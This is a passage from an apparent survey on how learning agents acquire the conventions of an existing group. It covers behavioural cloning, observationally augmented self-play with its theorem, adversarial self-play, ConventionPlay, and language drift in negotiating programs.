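Later theoretical results still depend on coverage. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) gives the first analysis of how many recordings cloning needs with several agents. The number depends on how well the recordings cover the states that a deviating player could reach, and games with no finite bound are easy to construct. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) finds that even a learner that reproduces the experts' behaviour exactly has no useful guarantee unless the recordings cover every state. For games with very large populations, *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) describes earlier bounds on cloning that grow exponentially with the number of steps. A few observations will rarely provide such coverage, so the agent has to get the missing information from the rewards and the assumption of equilibrium.

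### Groups that play poorly, mix conventions or change

That assumption easily fails. Suppose nine recordings show drivers keeping left and one shows a driver who strayed to the right. "Everyone keeps left" and "everyone keeps right" both give this set of recordings probability 0, because each rules out at least one of them. The coin-tossing equilibrium gives the set probability 1/1,024, so the agent selects it and concludes that it doesn't matter which side it chooses.

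The obvious fix is to assume that people sometimes make mistakes. If each driver breaks the left-hand convention 5% of the time, the data have a probability of 0.95⁹ × 0.05, or about 0.03, under that convention. This is about 30 times their probability if drivers chose sides by tossing a coin. The fix handles occasional mistakes but not bad habits that everyone shares. If all the drivers in a town brake later than they should, an agent that assumes equilibrium will expect them to brake in time. It would need recordings of their braking to learn that they brake late.

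When a group has several conventions, the agent can learn a code that fits every observation but that nobody in the group uses. Suppose Ann calls the red, blue and green landmarks a, b and c, while Bob calls them d, e and f. Three recordings might show Ann using a for red, Bob using e for blue and Ann using c for green. The code a, e, c fits all three and is an equilibrium, but neither Ann nor Bob uses it. An agent that knows who produced each recording can learn a separate code for each person, but it then needs enough data on each.

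Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, reduce how much an agent has to learn about each partner. They split its policy into a task module, which it uses with everyone, and a small module for each partner i. The probability of an action is proportional to the product of the two modules' outputs:

πᵢ(a | s) ∝ g(a | s) · gᵢ(a | z)

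Here g is the task module, gᵢ is the module for partner i, and z is a summary of the situation that the task module passes on. During training, a penalty pushes g towards the average of the agent's responses to all its partners. Suppose two players must pull the same lever out of eight, and only two give a reward. Over many partners, g learns to give each of these two a probability of about one half and to ignore the other six. With a new partner, the agent keeps g and starts a new partner module, so it only has to find out which of the two this partner prefers.

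Shih and colleagues tested this on lever games, a block-placing task and a one-colour version of Hanabi. Agents trained with the penalty generally adapted to new partners faster than agents trained with other methods, including one with separate modules but no penalty. Most of the partners were programs, but in one test the researchers built the partners from people's recorded choices.

They also studied whether people carry conventions from one task to another. Twenty-three pairs of people played each of three situations in a lever game five times, then played a changed version of the game. On their first try at the new version, they coordinated much better in a situation with the same two good levers as before than in one with a new pair of good levers. A convention can therefore outlast the task it arose in, at least between the same two people and over a few minutes.

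The method fixes the problem of mixed conventions, but the agent must practise with each new partner and receive rewards, whereas Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent only gets recordings. Shih and colleagues also assume that a partner's choice in one situation gives no information about the partner's choices in others. This is true of the islands, but it removes the links between situations that let an agent infer a lot from a few observations.

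Conventions that change over time cause a similar problem. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, so a set of recordings from before and after the switch would seem to show a country with two kinds of driver. If the agent knows when the switch happened, it can discard the older recordings. Otherwise, it has to notice the change after joining the group and adapt, as it would with an unfamiliar partner.

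### Partners who adapt to the newcomer

Lerer and Peysakhovich also assume that the group's policies stay fixed. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, consider groups whose members learn as they play. Two players repeat a simple game for T rounds, and each has private preferences. A population is "socially intelligent" if it meets two conditions:

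- **Consistency:** whatever the partner does, a member earns nearly as much as the best single action would have earned over the whole game.
- **Compatibility:** any two members do nearly as well together as in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium beats for both players.

*Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (2023) left open whether a single agent could learn to cooperate with every socially intelligent partner. Loftin and colleagues prove that these two conditions are not enough for an outsider to cooperate at the first meeting. Members might, for example, signal their preferences to each other with a few opening moves, like a secret handshake, then play whatever the group has agreed for that combination of preferences. Without observations, an outsider cannot know the handshake.

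Observations help only if the group's members are both compatible and consistent. If they are compatible but not consistent, they may punish one wrong opening move for the rest of the game. The outsider then has to copy the handshake perfectly, and may need to have seen nearly every possible opening. With four actions and a three-move handshake, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible openings. If members are consistent but not compatible, they may have settled into poor patterns with one another, and even unlimited recordings of these may not teach an outsider to cooperate well.

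When both conditions hold, the outsider can copy the group for the first few rounds, which is long enough to reach a good pattern of play, and then commit to one strategy for the rest of the game. It chooses this strategy so that the partner's best reply is, on average, at least as good for the partner as that pattern. A consistent partner will either keep to the pattern or switch to something it likes better.

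The agent therefore needs enough data to imitate the opening but not the whole game. In a game with two actions and 100 rounds, the main factor in the bound on the data is 2¹² = 4,096 if five rounds of imitation are enough. Imitating all 100 rounds would raise it to 2²⁰², or about 6 × 10⁶⁰. The result removes the need to assume fixed partners, but the recordings must include each player's private preferences, which an observer of real people would seldom know. It is also purely theoretical and covers only two-player repeated games.

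ConventionPlay, the method of Sriraman and colleagues, trains an agent to find out during play what its partner can do. They argue that an agent trained only with inflexible partners learns to follow, so it will accept a poor convention even from someone who would gladly have switched to a better one. Two such agents can also get stuck, each waiting for the other to choose. ConventionPlay trains agents at three levels:

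1. Self-play with many different seeds produces agents that each follow one fixed convention. The program sorts these into conventions by their cross-play scores.
2. Each second-level agent trains with partners from a random subset of the conventions, containing at least two but not all of them. It learns to adapt within that subset.
3. The final agent trains with partners from both lower levels. It has a memory of the interaction so far, which it can use to work out what kind of partner it has.

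Sriraman and colleagues tested the final agent in a 20-round game of matching one of eight actions, a task in which two players must meet at one of six landmarks, and a simulated workshop with five ways to make an object. For tests in which every convention had a different value, the table gives the average scores of ConventionPlay with its better-performing sorting method and of Fictitious Co-Play, a widely used way of training followers. The maximum is below 100 because some partners cannot follow the best convention.

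| Task | Fixed partners: Fictitious Co-Play | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Adaptive partners: Fictitious Co-Play | Adaptive partners: ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game | 37.4 | 36.6 | 24.0 | 52.6 |
| Landmarks | 56.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Workshop | 38.9 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

In the matching game with adaptive partners, a method called CoMeDi scored 48.1, which was better than Fictitious Co-Play, so ConventionPlay led it by much less.

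ConventionPlay does better with adaptive partners because it probes. When its partner in the matching game kept playing the least valuable action, ConventionPlay tried others for three to six rounds before matching it, whereas most rivals did so within three. Sriraman and colleagues put the loss from probing with fixed partners at no more than 5%. The loss was somewhat larger in the version of the workshop where only some conventions differed in value. ConventionPlay scored 74.3 there, and the best rival scored 81.3.

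The researchers also found that self-play discovers some conventions much more often than others. In a matching game with four equally good conventions, most training runs settled on the one that allowed the most actions. When they gave each convention equal weight in the next stage of training, scores with an even mix of partners rose by up to 40%. This matters for an agent joining an existing group because the group may use a convention that self-play rarely finds.

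ConventionPlay drops the assumption that partners cannot change, and it needs no recordings of the group. However, all the partners in these tests were programs, the tasks had at most eight conventions, and the agent can only prepare for conventions that self-play has found. Probing is harmless in a matching game, but on a road, trying the other side could cause a collision. Recordings avoid that risk, but they show only what people do with their usual partners, so a recording of two people speaking French does not show whether either also speaks English.

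## Observationally augmented self-play

A program can use recordings to decide where self-play starts. Lerer and Peysakhovich analyse this idea in a simplified form of self-play called best-response dynamics. One player starts with a policy, usually a random one. The partner switches to the best response to it, the first player switches to the best response to the partner's new policy, and they continue in turn. If they reach a point where neither changes, the two policies form an equilibrium.

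The starting policy determines which equilibrium the players reach. The starting policies that lead to a given equilibrium make up its basin of attraction. In the two-driver game, a driver draws his partner to whichever side he starts on, so the two basins are equally large. This only works if the drivers take turns changing sides. If two drivers on opposite sides switch at once, they end up on opposite sides again, and they can keep swapping forever.

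Observational initialisation changes only the starting policy. In each state that appears in the data, the program replaces the policy's action with the recorded one. It leaves the policy's other actions unchanged. It then runs the best responses as before, and these may overwrite the recorded actions.

Suppose a driver chooses a side on each of five roads and meets the same partner on all of them. Changing sides between roads is so dangerous that he does best to use the same side everywhere, whichever one his partner uses on most of the roads. The group he will join drives on the right. If the program picks each road's starting side by tossing a coin, half of the 32 possible starting policies have "right" on at least three roads, and these lead to everyone driving on the right.

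One observation of the group sets one road to "right". The other four roads then need to supply only two more, which happens in 11 of 16 cases. Further observations raise the chance as follows:

| Roads set by observation | Chance of reaching "right" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 1 |

The agent doesn't need to see every road, because the best responses determine the rest. The share it needs to see falls as the number of roads grows. With 101 roads and the same majority rule, observing ten raises the chance of learning the group's convention to about 0.85, and observing twenty raises it to about 0.99. A random start splits the roads nearly evenly between the two sides, so a few observed roads are usually enough to give the group's side a majority.

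### The theorem and its proof

Lerer and Peysakhovich first released their method with only experiments, and added a theorem in the version they published in 2019. The theorem applies to games in which each step towards a convention encourages further steps. To state this condition precisely, they need a way to compare policies.

Let A be an equilibrium. A policy π is at least as close to A as another policy π′, written π ≿ π′, if π takes A's action in every state where π′ does. For example, if A is "everyone keeps right", a driver who keeps right on roads 1, 2 and 3 is closer to A than one who keeps right only on roads 1 and 2. A driver who keeps right only on roads 4 and 5 can't be ranked against the second driver, because neither keeps right on every road where the other does.

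A game has Markov strategic complements if moving closer to an equilibrium never makes the partner's best response move away from it:

if π ≿ π′, then BR(π) ≿ BR(π′)

The five-road game has this property. If a driver drives on the right on more roads, his partner's best response either stays the same or changes from "left everywhere" to "right everywhere".

By Theorem 1, if the data in such a game come from equilibrium A, observational initialisation never shrinks A's basin of attraction. If the game also has finitely many states, there is at least one state whose observation makes the basin strictly larger.

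1. Take a starting policy π that already leads to A, and let π̄ be the same policy after the program has inserted the recorded actions. These actions come from A, so π̄ ≿ π. The partner's best response to π̄ is therefore at least as close to A as the best response to π, and the same holds after every later turn. Starting from π, the process reaches A after some number of turns. Starting from π̄, it must by then be at least as close to A as A itself, which is possible only if it has also reached A.
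2. Take a starting policy that does not lead to A, and change its actions to A's one state at a time. The last policy in this sequence is A, which is in its own basin, so some single change must carry the policy across the boundary. If the data include the state where this happens, observational initialisation brings the policy just before the change into A's basin. Any further observations only move it closer to A, so by the first step it stays there.

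In the five-road game, the second step could start from "left everywhere" and change the roads in order. The policy crosses the boundary at the third road. A driver who starts with "right" on roads 1 and 2 and "left" on the others would normally end up on the left, but with an observation of road 3 he ends up on the right.

The theorem does not establish how much larger the basin becomes, or which state matters. In a real traffic simulation, most states are like that of the driver waiting in the car park, and observing them may change nothing. The theorem also treats states as separate entries in a table. A neural network that learns to keep right on one road will usually do so on similar roads too, so one observation can have a wider effect, good or bad, than the theorem assumes.

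### When a correct observation does harm

The idea of complements comes from economics. *Robust Network Targeting with Multiple Nash Equilibria* (2024) gives the usual definition, in which a player who chooses a higher action gives others an incentive to do the same. For example, competing firms' outputs are complements if extra production becomes more profitable for the other firms when one firm produces more aggressively. Lerer and Peysakhovich show that in one-step games with several equilibria, this property implies their own condition, which is weaker because it restricts only how players respond to moves towards an equilibrium, not to every change.

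Many games lack even the weaker property, and in those games a correct observation can lead training away from the group's convention. Suppose Ann and Bob are planning a weekend away and both receive the same payoff. Ann decides whether to carry a tent and whether to carry sleeping bags. Bob has room for either food or sleeping bags. Without a tent, they stay in a hostel that has beds. The payoff is 3 for camping warm and fed, 2 for the hostel with food, 1 for camping warm but hungry, and 0 for a freezing night or a hostel without food. Carrying unneeded sleeping bags lowers the payoff by half a point.

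The convention in their group is that Ann carries the tent and sleeping bags and Bob carries the food. If the program starts with Ann carrying nothing, Bob's best response is to bring food for the hostel. Ann's best response to that is to bring the tent and sleeping bags, so the process reaches the convention.

Suppose the program has seen Ann carry the tent but has no record of the sleeping bags. It starts with Ann carrying only the tent. Bob's best response is to bring sleeping bags, because otherwise they would freeze, and Ann's best response is to keep bringing only the tent. They end up warm but hungry, and neither can do better by changing alone. Seeing half of the convention led to a worse result than seeing none of it. A second observation, showing that Ann also carries the sleeping bags, would fix this.

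The claim that a single recorded example may help and can never hurt is true only in games with Markov strategic complements. Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020) summarise the theory with this claim in *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*.

The theorem is also less useful in games where best-response dynamics rarely settle, because the basins may then contain few policies. In *The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics*, Wiese and Heinrich (2020) found that the share of games with random payoffs that converge approaches zero as the number of players or strategies grows. Coordination games are far from random, however. If all players share one reward, take turns, and switch strategies only when they gain, they cannot cycle, because each switch raises the shared reward.

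*On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games* (2026) credits the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts with showing that games with strategic complements limit where a broad class of adaptive processes can end up. This gives some reason to expect, but does not prove, that the argument carries over from exact best responses to the gradual adjustments of reinforcement learning.

### Forcing agreement with the data

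The program could instead fix the recorded actions permanently and let self-play choose only the rest. Lerer and Peysakhovich explain with a five-agent example why this can go wrong. In a driving version, five drivers each choose a side of the road, and each earns a point for every other driver on the same side. The group keeps right, and the data include one driver doing so.

Suppose the program forces that simulated driver to keep right, while the other four happen to start on the left. Each of the four earns 3 points and would earn only 1 by switching. The fifth earns nothing but would earn 4 on the left. Training stops at this false equilibrium, which lasts only because the program prevents the fifth driver from switching.

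If the program uses the observation only to set the starting policy, the fifth driver soon joins the others on the left. That is still the wrong convention for this group, but it is a real one. A researcher can easily detect the mistake by comparing the trained policies with the data, and then train again from another start. This check is impossible when the program forces the policies to agree with the data, because they will match it whether or not training has found the group's convention.

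### The training objective

Observationally augmented self-play (OSP) takes a middle course. It keeps the data in use during training, but as an incentive rather than a fixed constraint. Each simulated player i has a neural network with adjustable parameters θᵢ, and the program minimises this loss for each of them:

Lᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = L_RL(πᵢ | π₋ᵢ) − λ Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎∈Dᵢ log πᵢ(s, a)

The first term is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, which falls as the player earns more reward with the other simulated players. The second is the behavioural cloning loss, which falls as the policy gives higher probability to the recorded actions. The weight λ sets how much the data count relative to reward. The method is plain self-play when λ = 0 and close to plain cloning when λ is very large.

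The formula in the paper has a plus sign before λ, which must be a slip. If a policy raises the probability of a recorded action from 0.5 to 0.9, its logarithm rises from −0.69 to −0.11. Adding this to a loss that the program minimises would penalise the policy for agreeing with the group. Tucker and colleagues, who built on the method, avoid the problem by writing the data term as an error to be minimised.

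At each training step t, the program changes the parameters in the direction that reduces the combined loss:

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η(∇L_RL + λₜ∇L_data)

Here L_data is the cloning loss, ∇ is the gradient with respect to θᵢ, which measures how each parameter affects a loss, and η is a small step size. The weight λₜ can change during training.

The two-driver game shows what λ does. Suppose both simulated drivers keep left with probability p, and the data contain one observation of a driver keeping left. If the program adjusts p through the usual logistic function, each update changes its parameter in proportion to

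(1 − p)[p(2p − 1) + λ]

The term containing 2p − 1 comes from the reward. When p is below one half, this term is negative and pushes the drivers towards the right, most strongly at p = 1/4, where it equals −1/8. If λ is greater than 1/8, the data outweigh this push at every value of p, and training leads to the left from any starting point.

A smaller weight helps less. With λ = 0.05, the drivers end up on the left if p starts above about 0.44, compared with 0.5 without data. From lower starts, they settle at p ≈ 0.06, driving on the right but straying to the left about 6% of the time. This is another false equilibrium, because each driver would earn more by always driving on the right.

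To rule out such results, Lerer and Peysakhovich propose reducing λ towards zero during training. In the example, the drivers who stray 6% of the time would then stop straying and settle on the right. Drivers who had already moved past one half would stay on the left even once the data stopped influencing them. But if λ falls before p passes one half, the reward pulls the drivers back to the right.

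Reducing λ also keeps the agent from copying other people's mistakes. In the earlier example, nine recordings show drivers keeping left and one shows a driver straying to the right. With λ fixed at 1 and the data term averaged over the ten recordings, OSP settles at p ≈ 0.95, so the agent learns to keep left but still drives on the right about 5% of the time. Once λ falls to zero, p rises to 1.

Lerer and Peysakhovich found little difference between fixed and falling weights in their tests. Their recordings came from fully trained agents, which presumably made few mistakes that the learner would need to forget.

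In some settings, information supplied during training has exactly the same effect as information supplied at the start. For example, a designer can help a single learner by giving it a bonus whenever it moves to a more promising state, as scored by a function Φ. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2011) considers learners that estimate the future reward from each action in each state. He proved that a learner that starts with Φ added to its estimates and gets no bonus makes the same updates and choices as one that gets the bonus, provided both have the same experiences.

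That result does not show that OSP is equivalent to observational initialisation. OSP's data term favours particular actions rather than states that look promising, and it affects several players learning from one another. Even for one learner, the equivalence requires conditions that *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) describes as unrealistically strict.

The loss resembles earlier methods that combine demonstrations with reinforcement learning for a single agent. An agent learning a video game could eventually find a good policy without demonstrations, which mainly speed up learning. In OSP, the recordings identify the group's convention, which practice alone cannot do. Inverse reinforcement learning uses observed behaviour to infer what people want, whereas OSP takes the rewards as known and uses the behaviour to choose among policies that earn the same reward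 in training. Later methods replace the data term with a penalty for departing from a fixed model of the group.

### Traffic

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested OSP in three simulated games. They trained a group until it had a convention, then recorded states at regular intervals during its play, along with every member's actions. They trained a new agent in separate self-play with these recordings, using λ = 1, and placed it in the group. For comparison, they also trained agents by self-play alone and by cloning alone.

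In the traffic game, ten agents start at the edges of a grid and drive to destinations. At each step, an agent can move in one of four directions or stand still. It sees only nearby agents and the direction and distance of its own destination. It earns a reward of 1 each time it reaches its destination, and then gets a new destination. It loses 5 for colliding with another agent and 0.1 for hitting a wall.

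Training lasted 800,000 episodes. When the full collision penalty applied from the start, the agents learned never to move, because standing still was safer than driving among other untrained agents. The researchers therefore raised the penalty gradually over the first 400,000 episodes.

The researchers trained 20 groups of agents by self-play. By averaging the agents' movements at each point on the roads, they found that some groups had learned to keep left and others to keep right, two incompatible conventions that nobody had programmed. Twenty runs are enough to show that both conventions are common, but could miss a rarer one. If a third convention arose in one run out of ten, for example, there would be a 12% chance of not seeing it.

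With 20 observations, two for each driver, OSP reliably learned the convention of the group it would join. Its reward approached that of agents that had trained together and exceeded the average for agents from separate self-play runs. Cloning the same observations did not produce a competent driver. These results would be expected if self-play supplies the driving skill and the observations only have to show which side of the road to drive on.

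### Signals

The second game is the signalling game with three coloured landmarks and 20 symbols, which allows at least 6,840 codes. The speaker and listener both earn more the closer the listener is to the goal landmark. Speakers and listeners from separate self-play runs did badly together because they had learned different codes.

The researchers trained 135 pairs. Cloning was enough for a new speaker, whose policy consists of only three choices. It failed badly for a new listener, and with fewer than 1,024 observations its scores were too low to fit on the graph. A listener has to know how to move from any position as well as what each symbol means, and a few recorded movements cover very little of this.

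OSP produced good listeners from relatively few observations. The data include the speaker's choices as well as the listener's, so they push the simulated speaker towards the group's code during self-play. The simulated listener has to understand that speaker to earn a reward, so it can practise every symbol from thousands of positions, even if the recordings show each symbol only a few times.

The comparison with cloning is somewhat lopsided because the cloned listener has no simulator in which to practise moving, so its failure does not show that it misunderstood the symbols. A fairer comparison might use a listener that is first trained to walk to any named landmark and then learns from the recordings which symbol goes with which landmark. That would probably work well here, but the designer would have to separate the skill from the convention in advance, which OSP does not require.

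### Stag Hunt

In the first two games, the rival conventions were equally good and self-play could find both. The third game is a version of the stag hunt, where self-play tends to find only the worse convention. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) explains why in terms of basins of attraction.

Suppose a hunter earns h if both hunt and g if he hunts alone. If he forages instead, he earns c when the other hunts and m when both forage. He should hunt if he thinks the other will do so with at least probability

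p* = (m − g) / (h − c + m − g)

With h = 2 and c = m = 1, p* is 1/2 if a lone hunter earns nothing. If the stag gores lone hunters, so that g = −2, p* rises to 3/4. Two learners who both start above p* will encourage each other to hunt, and two who start below it will encourage each other to forage. If their initial beliefs are random and independent, both are above 3/4 1/16 of the time, and both are below it 9/16 of the time. In the remaining cases, the outcome depends on how quickly each learner learns.

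Hunting is even harder to learn when agents must also learn to move. In the version that Lerer and Peysakhovich used, two agents move for 100 rounds on an 8 × 8 grid with two plants and a stag. A plant gives 1 point to whoever steps on it. The stag gives 5 points to each agent if both step on it at the same time, and otherwise nothing. If two beginners were on random squares, each would be on a plant about once in 32 rounds, but both would be on the stag only once in 4,096. Beginners therefore learn to collect plants long before they have much experience of hunting together.

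None of the self-play runs learned to hunt, so the researchers had to change the rewards to create a group of hunters. They trained 40 pairs with no points for plants and 0.1 points for stepping on the stag alone, which made approaching it worthwhile even without a partner. They then recorded these hunters and trained new agents with the original rewards.

With a moderate amount of data, OSP agents often learned to hunt, and they earned almost as much reward on average as two hunters who had trained together. They did better than pairs of self-play agents that had trained together, because those pairs only collected plants. Cloning alone was again not enough to perform this well.

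This is probably the most important of the three results. In traffic, someone without any data could run self-play many times, and the group's convention would be among the results. In the stag hunt, self-play seems unlikely to produce the convention in any number of runs of the size the researchers tried. The data therefore have to affect training itself, because choosing among finished self-play agents would not work.

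A smaller basin generally takes more data to reach. In the five-road example, suppose a driver's best response is "right" only if his partner keeps right on at least four roads. The chance of reaching "right" from a random start is then 0.19. It rises to 0.31 after one observation, 0.5 after two, 0.75 after three and 1 after four. This fits the researchers' description of hunting as needing a "moderate" amount of data, although they did not compare the games directly.

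Peysakhovich and Lerer's earlier remedy was to make agents value their partners' rewards as well as their own. This helped pairs coordinate in several games, but making just one agent prosocial did little in the grid version of the stag hunt. Prosocial training also favours the convention with the highest total reward, whereas an agent joining an existing group needs to learn the one the group uses, even if it is worse.

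### Limits of the evidence

The theorem assumes exact best responses and uses the data only at the start, whereas the experiments used gradual learning and kept the data term throughout, as Tucker and colleagues also point out. Lerer and Peysakhovich did not prove that their three games have Markov strategic complements, though this is plausible for keeping to one side of the road and for hunting. The evidence that OSP works in these games therefore comes from the experiments alone. The theorem offers an explanation for why it works, but does not establish which other games it will work in.

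Tucker and colleagues found some independent support for OSP when they compared it with cloning in a game where three agents must each pull the correct lever after exchanging messages. OSP did much better over 20 trials, each with a newly trained group to join.

In all these experiments, Lerer and Peysakhovich used trained agents as the existing groups, and they trained the newcomers with the same learning method on the same or nearly the same rewards. This made the task easier, partly because the groups' conventions were close to true equilibria of the simulator, as the method assumes, and partly because self-play was already known to reach the conventions used in traffic and signalling. People may brake late, disagree among themselves, or care about things that the simulator leaves out, so a fairer test needs human behaviour. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human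 data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded human journeys to test a related method for driving.

Lerer and Peysakhovich acknowledge several of these limits. They note that OSP's success depends on the game and the training objective, and they leave open whether it would work with people in more complex environments. They also suggest that it might help if agents kept adjusting after joining the group, since theirs stop learning then. They studied only situations in which nobody gains by breaking the convention. Where interests partly conflict, an agent would need to learn the group's convention and also deal with partners who might exploit it.

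The recordings were also unusually complete, because each one paired an action with the exact state in which the agent took it. A simulator can easily supply that state, but someone watching real traffic sees a car move over without knowing what its driver saw in the mirror or where the driver was going.

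## Learning from signals without their contexts, and from human language

OSP learns from paired data, which record each action together with the situation in which someone took it. Tucker and colleagues argue that an observer often can't get such data. In their example, a French driver who arrives in England soon notices that cars keep left, and he can do the same without knowing what each driver saw. Their method, adversarial self-play (ASP), also uses unpaired data, which record only the actions.

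### Adversarial self-play

ASP borrows a technique from image generation. To produce realistic pictures of faces, researchers train two neural networks together. A generator makes pictures, and a discriminator learns to tell them apart from photographs. The generator learns to make pictures that the discriminator classifies as photographs. In ASP, the agent replaces the generator, and the group's recorded actions or messages replace the photographs.

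The agent's loss has three parts:

L(θ) = L_self-play(θ) + λ₀ L_paired(θ, P) + λ₁ L_unpaired(θ, U)

The first two parts are the same as in OSP, with λ₀ as the weight on a small set P of paired examples. The third part, weighted by λ₁, uses a large set U of unpaired examples. The discriminator receives one output from the agent and one example from U, and estimates which is which. It learns to tell them apart while the agent trains, and the agent's loss falls when the discriminator is wrong.

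Suppose the agent sometimes drives on the right. No English recording shows this, so the discriminator quickly learns that driving on the right comes from the agent. The agent's loss then rises whenever it drives on the right, even in situations that no paired example covers.

This only works if the recordings describe actions in a way that differs between conventions. A list of the lanes that cars used would distinguish England from France, but a list of steering-wheel turns would not, because drivers in both countries turn the wheel left and right about equally often.

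### What frequencies can rule out

Tucker and colleagues explain the benefit by counting policies. Suppose there are four equally common situations and two actions, L and R, and the group always does the same thing in the same situation. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible policies. If the unpaired data show that the group uses each action half the time, the policy must have L in exactly two situations, which leaves six:

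LLRR, LRLR, LRRL, RLLR, RLRL, RRLL

Four policies are left if the group uses L three quarters of the time, but only one is left if it always uses L. English traffic is like the second case, so the French driver can learn which side to use without any paired data.

In general, with S equally common situations and A actions, there are Aˢ policies. If the group uses action i in a share pᵢ of the situations, the number left is

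S! / [(p₁S)! (p₂S)! … (p_A S)!]

Suppose there are 100 situations and two actions, and the group uses each action in half of the situations. Knowing these frequencies reduces the number of possible policies from about 1.3 × 10³⁰ to 1.0 × 10²⁹. Each paired example halves the number of policies, so the frequencies rule out as many as three to four paired examples would. If the group instead uses one action in 90 of the situations, knowing the frequencies leaves about 1.7 × 10¹³ policies, which is about as many as 56 paired examples would leave. As Tucker and colleagues point out, unpaired data help most when some actions are much more common than others.

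They also use an approximation to conclude that the benefit fades as the number of actions approaches the number of situations. The exact formula gives the opposite result. With four situations, two equally common actions leave 6 of 16 policies possible, or 38%, while four equally common actions leave 24 of 256, or 9%.

More unpaired data cannot rule out any of the six policies, because all six produce L and R equally often. The agent needs paired examples to choose among them. One example, such as L in the first situation, leaves three policies, and a second leaves one or two. Without the unpaired data, the same two examples would leave eight policies and then four.

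The saving can be larger with signals. In the game with three landmarks and 20 symbols, a newcomer who overhears the three symbols in use, without seeing the landmarks, can narrow 6,840 possible codes to six. Learning the names of two landmarks then identifies the code.

The same ambiguity arises in image programs. A program that learns to turn horses into zebras from unmatched photographs could turn every left-facing horse into a right-facing zebra, and its output would still pass the discriminator. Tucker and colleagues observe that this rarely seems to happen, since the programs tend to add stripes to the horse they are given. An arbitrary signal does not resemble its meaning the way a horse resembles a zebra, so this tendency is unlikely to help an agent learn a code.

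### Three tests of the method

Tucker and colleagues followed much the same procedure as Lerer and Peysakhovich, pairing newcomers with members of a base team that had its own convention. They trained the newcomers with ASP, OSP or cloning.

The first test had a speaker and a listener. At each of 40 steps, the speaker saw the listener's position and sent the listener a message of 128 numbers. The listener saw only the message and either moved one unit in one of four directions or stayed still. Both received more reward as the listener approached a fixed target. The newcomers had between zero and six paired examples, and ASP also had 4,096 unpaired messages. Over 30 trials, ASP did significantly better than both other methods with two, three or four paired examples. With none or one, it could not match messages to positions.

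The second test used autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct it. Two autoencoders trained separately on handwritten digits will usually use different codes, so one cannot decode the other's numbers. Tucker and colleagues trained ten base autoencoders and gave the newcomers 2,048 unpaired codes from each. With only two numbers per image, ASP reproduced the overall shape of the base network's code but assigned the wrong digits to its regions until it had eight paired examples. With 32 numbers per image, 16 paired examples were enough for ASP to reconstruct more than the correct digit. With 32 examples, it reconstructed images nearly as well as an autoencoder using its own code. OSP did about as well as ASP when paired examples were very scarce or plentiful, and worse in between.

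The third test was the lever game in which OSP did much better than cloning. Three agents each received a number from 0 to 9 and had to pull the levers that matched the order of their numbers. The base agents pulled the levers in the right order over 95% of the time. Because the agents exchanged messages in two stages, the researchers used a separate discriminator for each stage. ASP made even fewer errors than OSP, a significant difference across the trials with four, six and eight paired examples.

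Tucker and colleagues summarise these results by saying that ASP matched other methods that had twice as much paired data, though they claim this only for some amounts of paired data in each test. ASP also had thousands of unpaired examples in the first two tests, so the comparison is fair only if these are easy to collect. Lane positions probably are, but the unpaired data in these tests were exact copies of the agents' internal messages, which an outsider would rarely have.

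### When the unpaired sample is too small

The discriminator treats anything missing from U as a sign of an outsider. If U contains only one action, the agent minimises this term of its loss by always taking that action, even if it then does badly at the task. Tucker and colleagues saw this kind of failure early in their work and fixed it by collecting more unpaired data and giving the discriminator less weight. The failure is easy to detect because the agent fools the discriminator while its reward in self-play drops.

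Rare but important actions are especially likely to be missing from a sample. If drivers brake hard in one recording out of 1,000, a sample of 100 recordings has a 90% chance of containing no hard braking. ASP would then discourage the agent from braking hard, and only the reward for avoiding crashes would encourage it. A large sample can cause the same problem if it comes only from quiet roads.

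The training produces a discriminator that can pick out behaviour unlike the majority's, and Tucker and colleagues also worry that someone could use it to target people who behave differently.

### Language drift

Human language is a much larger convention than any of these codes, but researchers have far more examples of it. From about 2017, many of them trained conversational programs in two stages. A program first learned to imitate human text, then practised a task with another program and received rewards for success. In the second stage, the programs' language often moved away from human language, which researchers call language drift.

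*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes three forms of drift reported in earlier work. Programs may lose grammar, shortening "is it a cat?" to "is cat?". They may change what words mean, using "an old teaching" for an old man. Their words may also stop matching their actions, as when a program agrees to one trade and then makes another.

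The rewards allow this because they depend on whether the two programs understand each other, not on whether a person would understand them. If the speaker starts to use "teaching" to mean "man" and the listener learns the new meaning, both get as much reward as before.

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained programs to negotiate. They collected 5,808 dialogues in which pairs of people divided a few books, hats and balls. Each person had private values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. A network that imitated these dialogues wrote fluent English but compromised too easily. The researchers then improved it by reinforcement learning, with a copy of itself as its partner. When both copies learned, they diverged from human language, so the researchers kept the partner fixed and gave the learner one update on the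 human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates.

They also tested a planning method. The network drafts ten replies, simulates five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sends the reply with the best average result. These are the average scores, with failed negotiations counted as zero:

| Method | Score with the imitation network | Score with people | Deals reached with people |
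|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

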